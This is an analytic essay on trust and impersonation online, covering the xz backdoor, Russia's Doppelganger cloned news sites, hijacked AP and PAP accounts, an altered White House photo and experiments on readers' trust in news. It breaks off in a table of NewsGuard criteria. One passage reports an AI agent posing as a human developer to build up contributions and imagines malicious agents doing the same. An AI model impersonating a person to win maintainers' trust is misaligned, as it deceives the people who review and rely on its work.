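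Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident when he noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, almost five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not their stable releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

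Identity vouching worked throughout. Jia Tan's signature on the release was genuine and came from the same person Collin had come to trust. Reliability vouching failed, although Collin had evidence that most endorsers never have. He had worked with Jia Tan for two years, and most of the work had been good. Vouch would not have stopped the attack either, because any sensible maintainer would have put Jia Tan on the list.

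The model of honest behaviour explains why Jia Tan's record offered so little protection. Being a trusted volunteer on a compression library brings a modest v, while access to servers around the world could be worth an enormous g to an intelligence service. No realistic probation period would make up the difference. If Jia Tan planned the backdoor from the start, the useful patches were a way to gain trust. A rule that requires longer service makes an attacker do more work, but it also lets the attacker know how much work is enough.

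AI may be making it easier to earn maintainers' trust. In February 2026 the security company Socket described an AI agent that presented itself as a developer called Kai Gritun. The agent opened more than 100 pull requests in about two weeks, and several well-known projects accepted some of its code. It seems to have been looking for paid work, and Socket found nothing malicious in its contributions. But somebody with worse intentions could run many such agents, each building up a record within days, and wait.

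Reducing g, the amount that any one trusted person can steal, is more promising. If a second maintainer has to approve each change, an attacker must win over two people or operate both maintainer identities. If distributions had built the software from the public repository instead of a maintainer's package, the script that activated the xz backdoor would have been missing. And if the login program loads fewer outside libraries, a compression tool's maintainer has no route into it. Developers of the affected Linux software have since made this last kind of change.

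These measures take effort, and a project with one volunteer has no second maintainer to ask. But they limit the damage from misplaced trust, which better vetting can't do. Freund had no opinion about Jia Tan and did not need one, because he could measure the delay and read the code.

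## Cloned news sites, hijacked accounts and an altered official photograph

Jia Tan needed more than two years to earn one maintainer's trust. Impersonating an institution that people already trust is usually quicker, whether by copying its appearance or by breaking into a channel it uses. Both methods lower q, the chance that a message comes from its stated source. The message is true with a probability of about q × r, where r is the chance that the source is right. An institution can also lower r by misleading people under its own name, and checking the sender's identity will not reveal this.

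### Copies of Der Spiegel and The Guardian

From May 2022, Facebook posts and adverts led people in Germany to fake articles that seemed to come from Der Spiegel, Bild and other well-known publications. Some claimed that sanctions against Russia would leave Germans short of bread, butter and beer. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado et al., 2022), a report by the research group EU DisinfoLab, gave the campaign its name and documented copies of at least 17 news outlets, including The Guardian, on more than 50 domains.

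The operators bought news outlets' names under other domain endings, of which 1,589 were on the market. Der Spiegel's real address is spiegel.de, and they bought addresses such as spiegel.ltd and spiegel.work. Sometimes they also changed a letter, as in blld.live for Bild. Owning its name under every ending, at €20 a year each, would cost Der Spiegel nearly €32,000 a year, and misspellings would still be available.

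The menus and other links on the fake pages led to the genuine site, so a suspicious reader who clicked around would have found real journalism. The false article appeared only at its exact address, and anyone who entered only the domain reached the real outlet's site. Some articles appeared only to visitors in Germany, while everyone else saw "Old Sultan", a Brothers Grimm fairy tale, so a moderator in another country who checked a reported link might have found nothing wrong. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, the technical half of the investigation, traced this sorting of visitors to Keitaro, a program that advertisers use to track their campaigns.

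The operators also used the fake sites to support one another's claims. In July 2022 a copy of the Ukrainian news site RBC ran a poll asking whether people would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Nine days after the poll closed, a video on a fake Bild site reported that 68% of the Ukrainians who answered had chosen Russia. A reader who looked for the poll would have found it on what seemed to be an independent Ukrainian site, although the same people ran both. On another fake Bild site, Alaphilippe and colleagues found poll results written into the page's code before anyone voted.

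The campaign later turned to American readers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes washingtonpost.pm, a nearly identical copy of the Washington Post's site. The copy published articles against US support for Ukraine under the names and photographs of real Post reporters. Search engines generally did not list the fake sites, so the operators had to bring readers to them. CORRECTIV (2024) reports that on an afternoon in June 2024, hundreds of fake X accounts began sharing an invented Spiegel article claiming that the German government had frozen pensions to pay for weapons for Ukraine. According to CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), the campaign also used Meta's advertising system heavily.

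In 2022 Alaphilippe and colleagues suspected Russia but could not rule out that someone was framing it. The FBI, with better evidence, attributes the campaign to two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff to President Putin. Social Design Agency's founder had taken notes from at least 20 meetings with the presidential administration, and file names on the company's translation invoices matched headlines on the fake sites. In one note, the founder reminded staff that each story should seem to come "from a German to a German".

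### Why a valid certificate did not help

The fake Bild site at bild.asia had a web certificate. Its operators could get one without breaking into a certificate authority because they had paid for the domain and so controlled it. The browser correctly established that the reader had reached bild.asia, but no certificate authority had checked whether the domain belonged to Bild.

Some certificates, issued after a stricter check, also name the company behind a site. Browsers used to show that name beside the address, but Chrome and Firefox stopped in 2019, partly because users paid little attention to it. The name could also mislead. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky, unconnected to the payments company Stripe, and obtained one of these certificates for it.

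A password manager would not have offered a saved login on a cloned site, because it checks the whole address and ignores the logo, but few people log in to read a single article.

The certificates helped investigators more than readers. The operators had put bild.asia behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic between a website and its visitors and hides the real server's location. Qurium located that server by finding the site's certificate on it. It then wrote scripts to search for domains with similarly unusual endings and collect their certificates. Starting from five domains, the team found more than 50, hosted in only a few places, and concluded that one operator probably ran them all.

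A publisher can also use Certificate Transparency logs to find look-alike domains, as Der Spiegel could by searching new entries for its own name. Google can report a false certificate for google.com as the CA's mistake, but a certificate for spiegel.ltd is correct, so Der Spiegel has to challenge the domain instead, through the company that sold it or in court.

The US government seized 32 domains in September 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, it relied on laws against money laundering and trademark violations. Prosecutors needed to show only that people under sanctions had paid for the domains or that the sites used registered logos, not that any article was false. An advantage of acting against impersonation is that no official has to judge what the press may say.

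The seizure did not end the campaign, because replacing a domain is cheap. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a professionally managed network that still copies Western news outlets on a large scale, using domain names with substituted endings, misspellings and added words.

### How many readers it reached

Alaphilippe and colleagues thought the campaign had failed by September 2022, because most of its engagement was likes the operators had bought. Real users left comments such as a joke that the author had earned an 800-rouble bonus.

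Bavaria's domestic intelligence agency, BayLfV, published better figures. Its *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* analyses two servers that the operators used from May 2023 to July 2024. They set up 7,983 links to articles ("campaigns" in their software) in that period. The surviving click data cover 250 days from 1 November 2023 and total 828,842 clicks, or about 3,300 a day across all the target countries and at least 100 per link on average. Even popular articles lost their readers within 24 hours.

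The number of people deceived was probably much smaller than the number of clicks. Some clicks came from bots and some from the operators testing their own links. Many links did not lead to fake sites, since the operators also promoted genuine articles that suited Russia's purposes, including a press release from Germany's statistics office. The copied outlets that BayLfV lists as frequently used account for about 2,600 of the 7,983 links. But the agency saw only two servers, so the campaign's total reach was larger than the agency's figures.

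Linna (2025), citing a Lund University study, reports that Social Design Agency spread about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024. The study, *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), draws on more than 3,000 leaked documents. It concludes that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had used countermeasures to its own advantage.

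The FBI's evidence includes an internal document from the agency, a Kremlin contractor. It summarises 15 publications about the campaign, from Meta, the Washington Post and others, and presents them as a sign that Western countries feared the campaign's effectiveness. This suggests that a contractor can use a foreign report about its danger to show that it is earning its money. Publishers still need to warn readers about copies of their sites, but the number of warnings is a poor measure of how many people the copies fooled.

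When a stranger posted a link to an apparent Spiegel article in those years, q, the probability that the article really came from Der Spiegel, was well below 1, even though Der Spiegel was as careful as ever. Readers could raise q by typing spiegel.de themselves and searching for the article there.

### What AI has changed

Copying a website never needed AI, since a browser receives most of the code. Writing convincing text in other languages was harder. Qurium found that the operators relied on automatic translation in 2022, and many of their articles contained obvious errors. A fake Süddeutsche Zeitung article described a German family who liked Siberia so much that they applied for Russian citizenship. The percentages in one poll added up to 95.

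Current language models produce fluent German, French or Latvian, so readers can no longer count on clumsy wording to expose a fake. The operators reacted to events so quickly that BayLfV presumed they were using such models by 2024 to follow the news. The FBI found that the campaign had apparently used AI to make images and videos for adverts attacking US politicians. The campaign's Facebook pages had names such as CNN California.

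Operation Overload, a related Russian campaign, puts the logos of real news outlets on invented videos. Researchers counted 230 separate items in the year to June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled. Most of the later items were made with AI tools. One video combined real footage of a French academic with a cloned voice that urged Germans to riot.

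These figures measure the operators' output and don't show whether anyone believed it. Doppelganger could produce plenty of material before these tools existed, but it struggled to attract readers. AI doesn't obviously solve that problem, although fake accounts that can hold a conversation may do better than ones that paste the same comment thousands of times.

AI also makes it cheaper to invent an outlet. Doppelganger already did this with Recent Reliable News, which was called Reliable Russian News until the spring of 2022. There q was 1, because the site really did publish its articles, but r was low and new visitors had no way of knowing that. But an unknown name persuades fewer people than Der Spiegel's, which is probably why the operators still copy real outlets in 2026.

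### Two hijacked news agencies

Readers can spot a copied site by checking its address, but this doesn't help when someone breaks into the genuine channel. On 23 April 2013, a false report appeared on the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account after someone sent phishing emails to the news agency's staff to get into its network.

East Idaho News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) and CultureMap Dallas' *Virtual Security Breach* give most of the times, and KNAU (2013) follows the stock market's recovery:

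| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The AP's account reports two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama |
| 1:10 p.m. | An account linked to the hacker movement Anonymous repeats the report and credits the AP |
| By 1:17 p.m. | AP staff disclose the break-in |
| Between 1:15 and 1:22 p.m. | Twitter suspends the account after about 4,000 retweets (accounts of the exact time differ) |
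| By 1:45 p.m. | Share prices are firmly back above the previous day's close |

MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index fell 143 points, about 1%. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's President Assad, claimed responsibility that afternoon.

The fall does not show that most traders believed the tweet. The Dow fell 7.1% on the first day of trading after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If traders expected a similar loss from an attack on the president, a 1% fall would be consistent with traders giving the tweet about a one in seven chance of being true. This is only a rough estimate, because some people and programs sell before checking.

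One in seven would have been a plausible estimate. Nearly everything on the AP's account really came from the AP, so its average q was close to 1, but q was much lower for this message. Suppose hijackers use a major news account to announce an attack on the president once every ten years, and a real attack of this kind happens once every fifty. In fifty years there would be five false announcements and one true one, so q for such an announcement would be one in six. These rates are invented, but they show why a careful reader waits for a second source.

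The Anonymous account only repeated the AP's tweet, so it did not independently confirm the report. Good confirmation had to come through channels that the intruder did not control. The AP reported the break-in on its other Twitter accounts and its Google+ page. According to Crabtree (2013), the AP's White House reporter, Julie Pace, told colleagues in person as they gathered for the daily briefing. The president's spokesman, Jay Carney, said that he had just been with Obama, who was fine. An intruder would have found it very hard to take over all of these channels.

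The Polish Press Agency (PAP) is state-owned and supplies news to other newsrooms. On 31 May 2024, nine days before Poles voted in the European elections, two false dispatches appeared in its service. Notes from Poland (2024) reports that the first came out at 2:00 p.m. and announced that Poland would call up 200,000 citizens on 1 July and send them to Ukraine.

PAP removed the first dispatch after eight minutes, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian hack leads to false news agency story about Polish mobilization*. The text reappeared at 2:20 p.m., and PAP quickly removed it again. heise online's *Ukraine war* reported that PAP denied being its source. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister responsible for digital affairs, called the report false on X and blamed a cyberattack directed from Russia, as did the prime minister, Donald Tusk. That evening PAP's management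 confirmed that there had been an attack, Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024) reported.

The officials blamed Russia before any investigation could have finished, so their early statements are evidence only of what they suspected. The second dispatch shows that PAP had deleted the text without shutting out whoever posted it.

The Independent described the report as unprofessional-looking, and its appearance may have helped to expose it. A better-written forgery might have lasted longer. AI would help a hijacker most with the writing, since anyone can now use it to imitate an agency's house style.

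### Would signatures have stopped the hijackers?

A signature helps against a hijacker only if the hijacker can't produce one. If PAP's publishing system had signed every dispatch automatically, it would have signed the false one too, just as Nikon's camera signed the pug image. Bluesky posts are also signed, but the server that hosts an account usually holds the signing key, so someone who steals the password can publish a false post with a valid signature.

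PAP would have needed to keep its signing key away from the publishing system, for example in a small device that an editor has to touch to approve each dispatch. The intruder could still have put unsigned text on the website. This would work well for other newsrooms that receive PAP's dispatches, because their software could hold back anything unsigned. It would do little for ordinary visitors, who would not notice a missing signature, since hardly any news text carries one.

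An agency could also require two editors to approve urgent news. Suppose three editors hold keys, any two must sign, and each key has a 1% chance of having been stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief holds at least two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. But the risks are not independent, because the same deceptive email can reach all three editors. The rule would also delay genuine news by a minute or so, which matters to agencies that compete to be first.

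Twitter began offering a second login step the month after the AP incident. This is much simpler than signing every post, and it would probably have stopped someone who had only a stolen password. In both the AP and PAP cases, only q fell. The agencies were as reliable as before, but someone else published under their names for a few minutes.

### The White House photograph

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota, the previous Sunday. Protesters alleged that one of the church's pastors was a senior local official of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photo of the arrest on X at 10:21 a.m., according to LBC's *White House posts digitally altered picture of woman arrested after ICE protest*. Levy Armstrong looks calm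 in it.

The White House then posted a version in which she was sobbing. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that her face also appeared darker. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" arrested for "orchestrating church riots". The picture looked realistic and carried no watermark or other sign of editing, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*.

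Detection software was unreliable. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's detection tool first indicated that Google's own AI had altered the image, but a later test labelled it authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Comparing the picture with Noem's version was much more effective for identifying the alteration. Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest the next day, Fortune (2026) reported.

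A senior White House official confirmed the alteration to NBC News and called the picture a "meme", according to Tech Newsday's *White House confirms altered image of Minnesota protester shared as meme* (2026). When The Intercept asked about the picture, a spokesperson pointed to a post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, that ended with "The memes will continue."

The claim that the account's posts are not always meant literally has some merit. Fortune (2026) noted in a later article that the Trump administration had often posted cartoonlike AI images on official channels. Nobody would mistake those for news photographs, but this picture was a realistic edit of a real photo, and its caption announced a real arrest. Someone who had not seen Noem's post had no reason to suspect a joke.

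No identity check could have caught this, because the picture came from the White House and q was close to 1. An editing program might have recorded in the file that AI was used, but a publisher can remove that record before posting, and the IPTC advises news publishers to do so.

A signature would only have stopped the White House from disowning the picture, and it didn't want to disown it. The theory that institutions are careful because they have something to lose assumes that exposure embarrasses them. Dorr's answer suggests that the White House expected its supporters not to mind the exposure, or even to enjoy it.

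The White House account may still be a good source for the president's schedule, but r is now lower for its photographs of political opponents. An apology and a promise to label edited pictures would have limited the damage, but the promise of more memes means any realistic picture on the account might be one. In September 2026 Donald Trump posted a picture on his own network, Truth Social, of himself greeting China's President Xi Jinping at an airport. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene*, an edit appears to have removed both first ladies, though reports differ on what it changed.

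A call to Mitch McConnell's office was enough to cast serious doubt on the fake hospital picture of him. In Levy Armstrong's case, asking the source would have led people to accept a false picture, so they needed evidence from outside the institution that published it. Fortunately for her, a cabinet secretary had already posted the original, and video of the arrest existed. For someone arrested without either, a bystander's signed photograph of the kind Apple now offers could be the best available evidence.

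## How readers respond to known sources

The argument for vouching depends on people turning to institutions they trust when they can't tell real content from fake. PinkNews' *AI fatigue may strengthen trust in news media* (January 2026) reported that news leaders thought the flood of "AI slop" would increase support for the news media, though they have an interest in believing this.

Researchers have usually tested the idea by asking readers what they think, and occasionally by recording what they do. In the most relevant experiment, readers' answers contradicted their actions.

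### A quiz for newspaper readers

The economist Filipe Campante suspected that trustworthiness would become more valuable if AI made it scarce. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he could test this because one of his co-authors, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a large centre-left German newspaper. Campante, Durante and colleagues published the results in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025) and presented fuller figures under the same title in July 2026.

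Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors by pop-up window to take a short quiz. Each of the 17,199 participants got one of two quizzes at random. The treatment group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left picture, the right one, both or neither. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken.

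Participants answered 28% of the AI quiz's questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Only 207 of about 8,500 people got all three questions right. The control group answered 88% correctly.

Afterwards the researchers asked both groups about misinformation and trust. For about 6,000 people, they also had data on visits to SZ's website and on whether subscribers cancelled.

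| What the researchers measured | Evidence | Typical level | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation, from 0 to 6 | Stated | 5.6 | +0.22 |
| Trust in SZ, out of 3 | Stated | 2.91 | −0.02 |
| Trust in X, out of 3 | Stated | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| Daily visits to SZ in the next three days | Observed | 4.7 | +0.11 (about 2.5%) |
| Still subscribed after five months | Observed | 96.5% | +1.1 points |

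In their 2025 paper, Campante and colleagues found that concern rose by 0.3 standard deviations and trust in news, including SZ, fell by 0.1. The 2026 slides report a fall in trust of 0.05. Averaging probably explains the difference, because the figures in the slides work out to a fall of 0.04 to 0.07 for each outlet and about 0.09 for an index combining all six.

The quiz made people trust SZ slightly less and visit it slightly more. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI adds the same amount of error everywhere, but a careful outlet can filter some of it out. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 20 wrong. AI then adds 20 errors to each, but the newspaper's checks catch 19 of its 20. The newspaper now has 3 errors and the feed has 40. Readers are right to trust both less, but choosing the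 newspaper now spares them 37 errors instead of 18.

The model also implies that a newspaper without good checks would lose readers. If all 20 new errors got through, the newspaper would have 22 and the feed 40, so the gap would still be 18, but the newspaper would be much less accurate than before. The experiment tested only how readers reacted when they learned that they couldn't spot fakes themselves, not how well SZ filters them out.

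Readers averaged 0.11 extra visits a day over the first three days, or roughly one a day for every nine readers. From the sixth day onwards, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern or trust.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4% of the control group had cancelled, compared with about 3% of the treatment group, so the quiz cut cancellations by roughly a third. The researchers estimate that keeping those subscribers is worth €456,000 a year to SZ. But in a treatment group of about 3,000, the difference is about 35 people, and given the statistical uncertainty, the reduction could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Cancellations are still better evidence than stated intentions, because these people were paying for the newspaper. Stated willingness to pay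 did not measurably change.

### Subscribers and strangers

SZ's subscribers, who made up 94% of the participants, don't represent the general public well. Almost half of the participants were 60 or older, and their average trust in SZ was 2.91 out of 3 even without the AI quiz. In a survey for the UK government's *Value of BBC News* in early 2025, 67% of adults said they trusted the news, but only 15% trusted it "a great deal". The countries and questions differ, but SZ's readers are clearly unusual in how much they trust their newspaper.

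Even among them, the extra visits came from people who already read SZ a lot. Heavy readers, who averaged more than 11 visits a day, made about one extra visit every four days. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, became just as worried about misinformation but did not measurably visit more often. They may have increased their visits by the same 2.5%, but the experiment could not detect one extra visit every four months. Even that increase would not have made them regular readers.

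The rise in visits was larger among readers with little previous interest in politics, who used the extra visits mainly for political and economic news. This result is more encouraging for the idea that vouching can reach new people. However, the preregistered plan for the experiment in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) included a comparison of heavy and light readers but not this one, so the result deserves less weight.

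The quiz also came from SZ itself, and a newspaper that shows readers how hard it is to spot fakes is advertising its own services. People who learn the same lesson from a hoax on TikTok may not think of SZ at all, and people who distrust newspapers would probably not have taken the quiz. Schellmann and colleagues describe a broad retreat from relationships with news organisations, and an experiment on subscribers can't show whether AI will reverse that retreat.

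A larger trial may show whether the effect on subscribers is real. Campante and colleagues (2025), in *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, registered an experiment with about 150,000 SZ subscribers, up from a planned 100,000. In late September 2025 they divided the subscribers into three equal groups. One group received an email linking to an article that used a quiz to teach them to spot deepfake videos, another received an email linking to an ordinary SZ story, and the third received no email. This design lets the researchers separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of getting an email.

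Each group is about 16 times as large as those in the earlier subscription analysis, which should cut the statistical uncertainty to about a quarter. But many people will not have opened the email, which dilutes any effect. The researchers have not posted results in the trial registry. The results will again apply only to people who already subscribe to SZ.

### When readers doubt a real photo

The SZ quiz made readers worry about fakes in general, but readers can also suspect the outlet in front of them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site where academics write. Some saw the original photo from the agency EPA, with or without its credit line. Others saw a close copy made by the AI image generator DALL·E, with or without a label identifying it as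 AI-generated. Participants then chose whether to request the outlet's weekly newsletter. After that, the researchers asked them whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Agency photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Agency photo with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

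Almost half the participants took the real photo for an AI image, and naming the agency reduced that share by only about four percentage points. Participants had to answer yes or no, so many probably guessed, which makes the 47% weak evidence of active suspicion. But the guessing also counts against vouching, because the people who guessed had either not noticed the agency's name or not drawn any conclusion from it. The AI label wasn't much more effective, since nearly half of those who saw it said the picture was not AI-generated.

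The type of picture made no measurable difference to newsletter requests. However, people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to request the newsletter, even when the photo was real, and they had a lower opinion of the outlet's quality.

The researchers randomly assigned the pictures but could not assign what people believed about them, so this gap does not prove that suspicion drives readers away. People who already disliked the outlet might have been readier to think that it used AI. The researchers also asked about the picture after the newsletter decision, so people may have judged the picture to fit the choice they had just made.

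Adena and colleagues tried to get around this by using the AI label, the only part of the experiment that changed beliefs at random. People whom the label persuaded that the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet lower. The estimated effect on newsletter requests was also negative, but too imprecise to be conclusive.

If suspicion caused the whole 10-point gap, an honest outlet would lose about 4.7 points in newsletter requests because 47% of readers wrongly doubted its photo. The agency's credit persuaded about 4% of readers, so it would recover only 0.4 points. An outlet would have to get readers to notice that it vouches for its pictures before it could gain much from doing so.

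The newsletter requests are closer to actual behaviour than stated opinions are, because participants thought their choice was real even though the researchers never sent the newsletter. But the experiment used only one article, one photo and one outlet, and people may pay more attention to the credit on a picture that matters to them.

### Publishers' names and ratings

In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested whether a publisher's name helps people judge headlines. They showed 562 Americans 24 actual headlines formatted as Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey type, and some saw a large banner with its logo. This had no significant effect on how well people separated true headlines from false ones,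 or on which ones they said they would share. A repeat with 1,845 people, comparing only the grey type and the banner, gave the same result.

The explanation seems to be that a source's name usually adds little to what readers have already worked out from the headline. They will believe "Council raises parking fees" and doubt "Mayor marries robot" whoever published them. Trusted outlets mostly publish believable headlines, so the source and the headline usually lead readers to the same judgment. Dias, Pennycook and Rand tested this on 600 headlines from 60 sites and found that the more people trusted a site, the more plausible its headlines seemed to others who didn't know the source.

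A publisher's name should therefore matter when its reputation conflicts with a headline's plausibility, and a further experiment with 2,007 people confirmed this. Naming a trusted publisher made implausible headlines more believable, and naming a distrusted one made plausible headlines less believable. But trusted outlets rarely published headlines that implausible.

Plausible headlines from distrusted sites were much more common, and for these the publisher's name could mislead readers. The researchers checked 120 of them and found that 65 were entirely true and 34 contained a falsehood. They could not determine whether the other 21 were true. Naming the publisher would have reduced belief in more true headlines than false ones.

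These headlines date from 2018 or earlier. If AI now makes it easier to write believable falsehoods, readers will learn less from a headline's plausibility and more from the publisher's name. This possibility is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but not evidence that vouching now works better. The experiment also recorded only how participants rated headlines and what they said they would share.

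Information about sources has had more effect in other settings. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (2024) describes a simulated social network in which such information helped people tell true posts from false ones and made them engage less with the false ones. The researchers suggest that people avoid sharing doubtful content partly to protect their own credibility. If so, the effect depends on readers' concern for their reputations as well as on the publisher's reputation.

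#### Ratings instead of names

A rating might help readers who have never heard of an outlet. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested whether ratings changed what people read. In May and June 2020 they offered a random group of Americans an incentive to install a browser extension from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The extension puts a green shield beside links to reliable sites and a red one beside links to unreliable sites. Of this group, 95% installed it, and 80% still had it running in the last week.

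The researchers recorded the browsing of 968 participants for several weeks. On average, the shields did not measurably change how much news people read from unreliable sites, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. The shields also had no effect on trust in the media or on belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

Most people had little room to improve, since more than 65% had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the shields were on. It was 8.6% higher in the two weeks after NewsGuard began to charge and the shields disappeared. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people kept applying what they had learned from the shields. But this group was only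 about 97 of 968 people, divided between the two groups in the experiment, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Platforms could also use ratings to decide what to show, so that readers wouldn't have to notice the ratings themselves. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked nearly 2,000 people how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. Ordinary people were fairly good at recognising sites that were not credible, and the researchers thought platforms might usefully give more prominence to the sites people trusted.

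The crowd did much worse when Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who didn't know a site. Not having heard of a site is evidently a good reason to doubt it, since most people have heard of the major outlets. But doubting unfamiliar sites also puts honest new publications at a disadvantage, like newcomers to online communities who have to earn trust under a new name.

### Labels on pictures

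Content Credentials could give readers more information about a picture than its publisher's name does. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested them on 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024 (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). Each person saw previews of six articles, three from a widely trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one (in Britain, BBC News and The Sun). The previews had no credentials, only a logo, a logo with the source, date and place, or a full panel that also listed checks and edits.

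People who saw the credentials found the pictures more transparent and credible and trusted the outlet more. The experiment was large and randomised, but it measured opinions in a survey, not what people chose to read.

The credentials in it were also mock-ups. The researchers invented any details of a picture that were not public and used the same placeholder text in every section on edits. That is a reasonable way to test a design, but it means that trust rose without any signature behind the label, so a forger's official-looking panel might raise trust just as well. Trattner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Feng and others, in which labels on social media helped people detect manipulative content but also reduced their trust in credible sources.

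The BBC has studied the same question since 2021, and its results depend heavily on who answers. The BBC's *Does provenance build trust?* reports that 83% of 1,200 people trusted its media more after seeing its Content Credentials. But these people had chosen to take part and answered three multiple-choice questions, and the BBC had no comparison group. People who open a panel of information about a photo and then give feedback are likely to care about where photos come from.

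The BBC's other research was less favourable. Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues write in *Media Provenance* that provenance information had a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some increases, including among people who don't normally use the BBC. They also found that, without the information, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, stock images less, and the newsroom's own editorial images least. With it, people trusted all three equally. The ranking without the information counts against the claim that people prefer institutions, because people most trusted the pictures with the least institutional backing.

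In the BBC's live trial, journalists on its fact-checking team, BBC Verify, compare a picture from the public with other sources, locations and weather records. They list what they checked, and the BBC signs the list together with the picture. Readers still have to trust that the journalists did the work, but they can see which checks they list and repeat some of them.

### Checking a claim

Surveys sometimes ask people where they would go to check a story they suspect is false, as the Reuters Institute did in 2025. The answers show what people intend to do, but not whether they check or what happens when they do. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023) reports that people who searched online to evaluate false stories could end up believing them more. A search can, for example, lead to other sites that repeat the claim.

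Corrections may not need to come from an institution to work, either. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, showed 102 people misinformation on X, followed by a correction from either expert fact-checkers or ordinary users. Both kinds of correction reduced people's confidence in the false claims. *Trust the crowd* describes the crowd as being as effective as the experts, but with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The evidence that both worked is therefore stronger than the evidence that they worked equally well. The study also measured only confidence and willingness to repost, not actual reposts.

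AI assistants create another difficulty for institutions by retelling the news under an outlet's name. In May 2025 BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* surveyed 2,000 British adults and found that many wrongly assumed AI summaries of the news were accurate. When people noticed mistakes, they blamed the news provider as well as the AI company, even if the assistant had introduced the error. In the earlier formula, an inaccurate summary lowers q, the chance that the message really comes from the BBC, but readers react as if r, the BBC's reliability, had fallen.

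## Who decides which institutions count

In the browser experiment by Aslett and colleagues, NewsGuard's shields hardly changed what the average person read. The scores behind the shields can matter more when advertising agencies, social networks or chatbot makers use them, unseen by readers, to decide which sites get money and attention. Whoever compiles such ratings has epistemic power, the power to influence what other people believe or whom they count as believable. Three schemes now certify news outlets, and each gives this power to different people.

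### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard's journalists give each news site a score from 0 to 100. *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. It also gets the points for any criterion that doesn't apply, such as advertising labels on a site without adverts. Two invented sites show how the scores add up. The first is an honest local site that volunteers run without much paperwork. The second is a well-organised site that names its owner and staff but repeats false claims made by the government that owns it.

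| Criterion | Points | Volunteers' site | Government's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false content | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
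| Names the people in charge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
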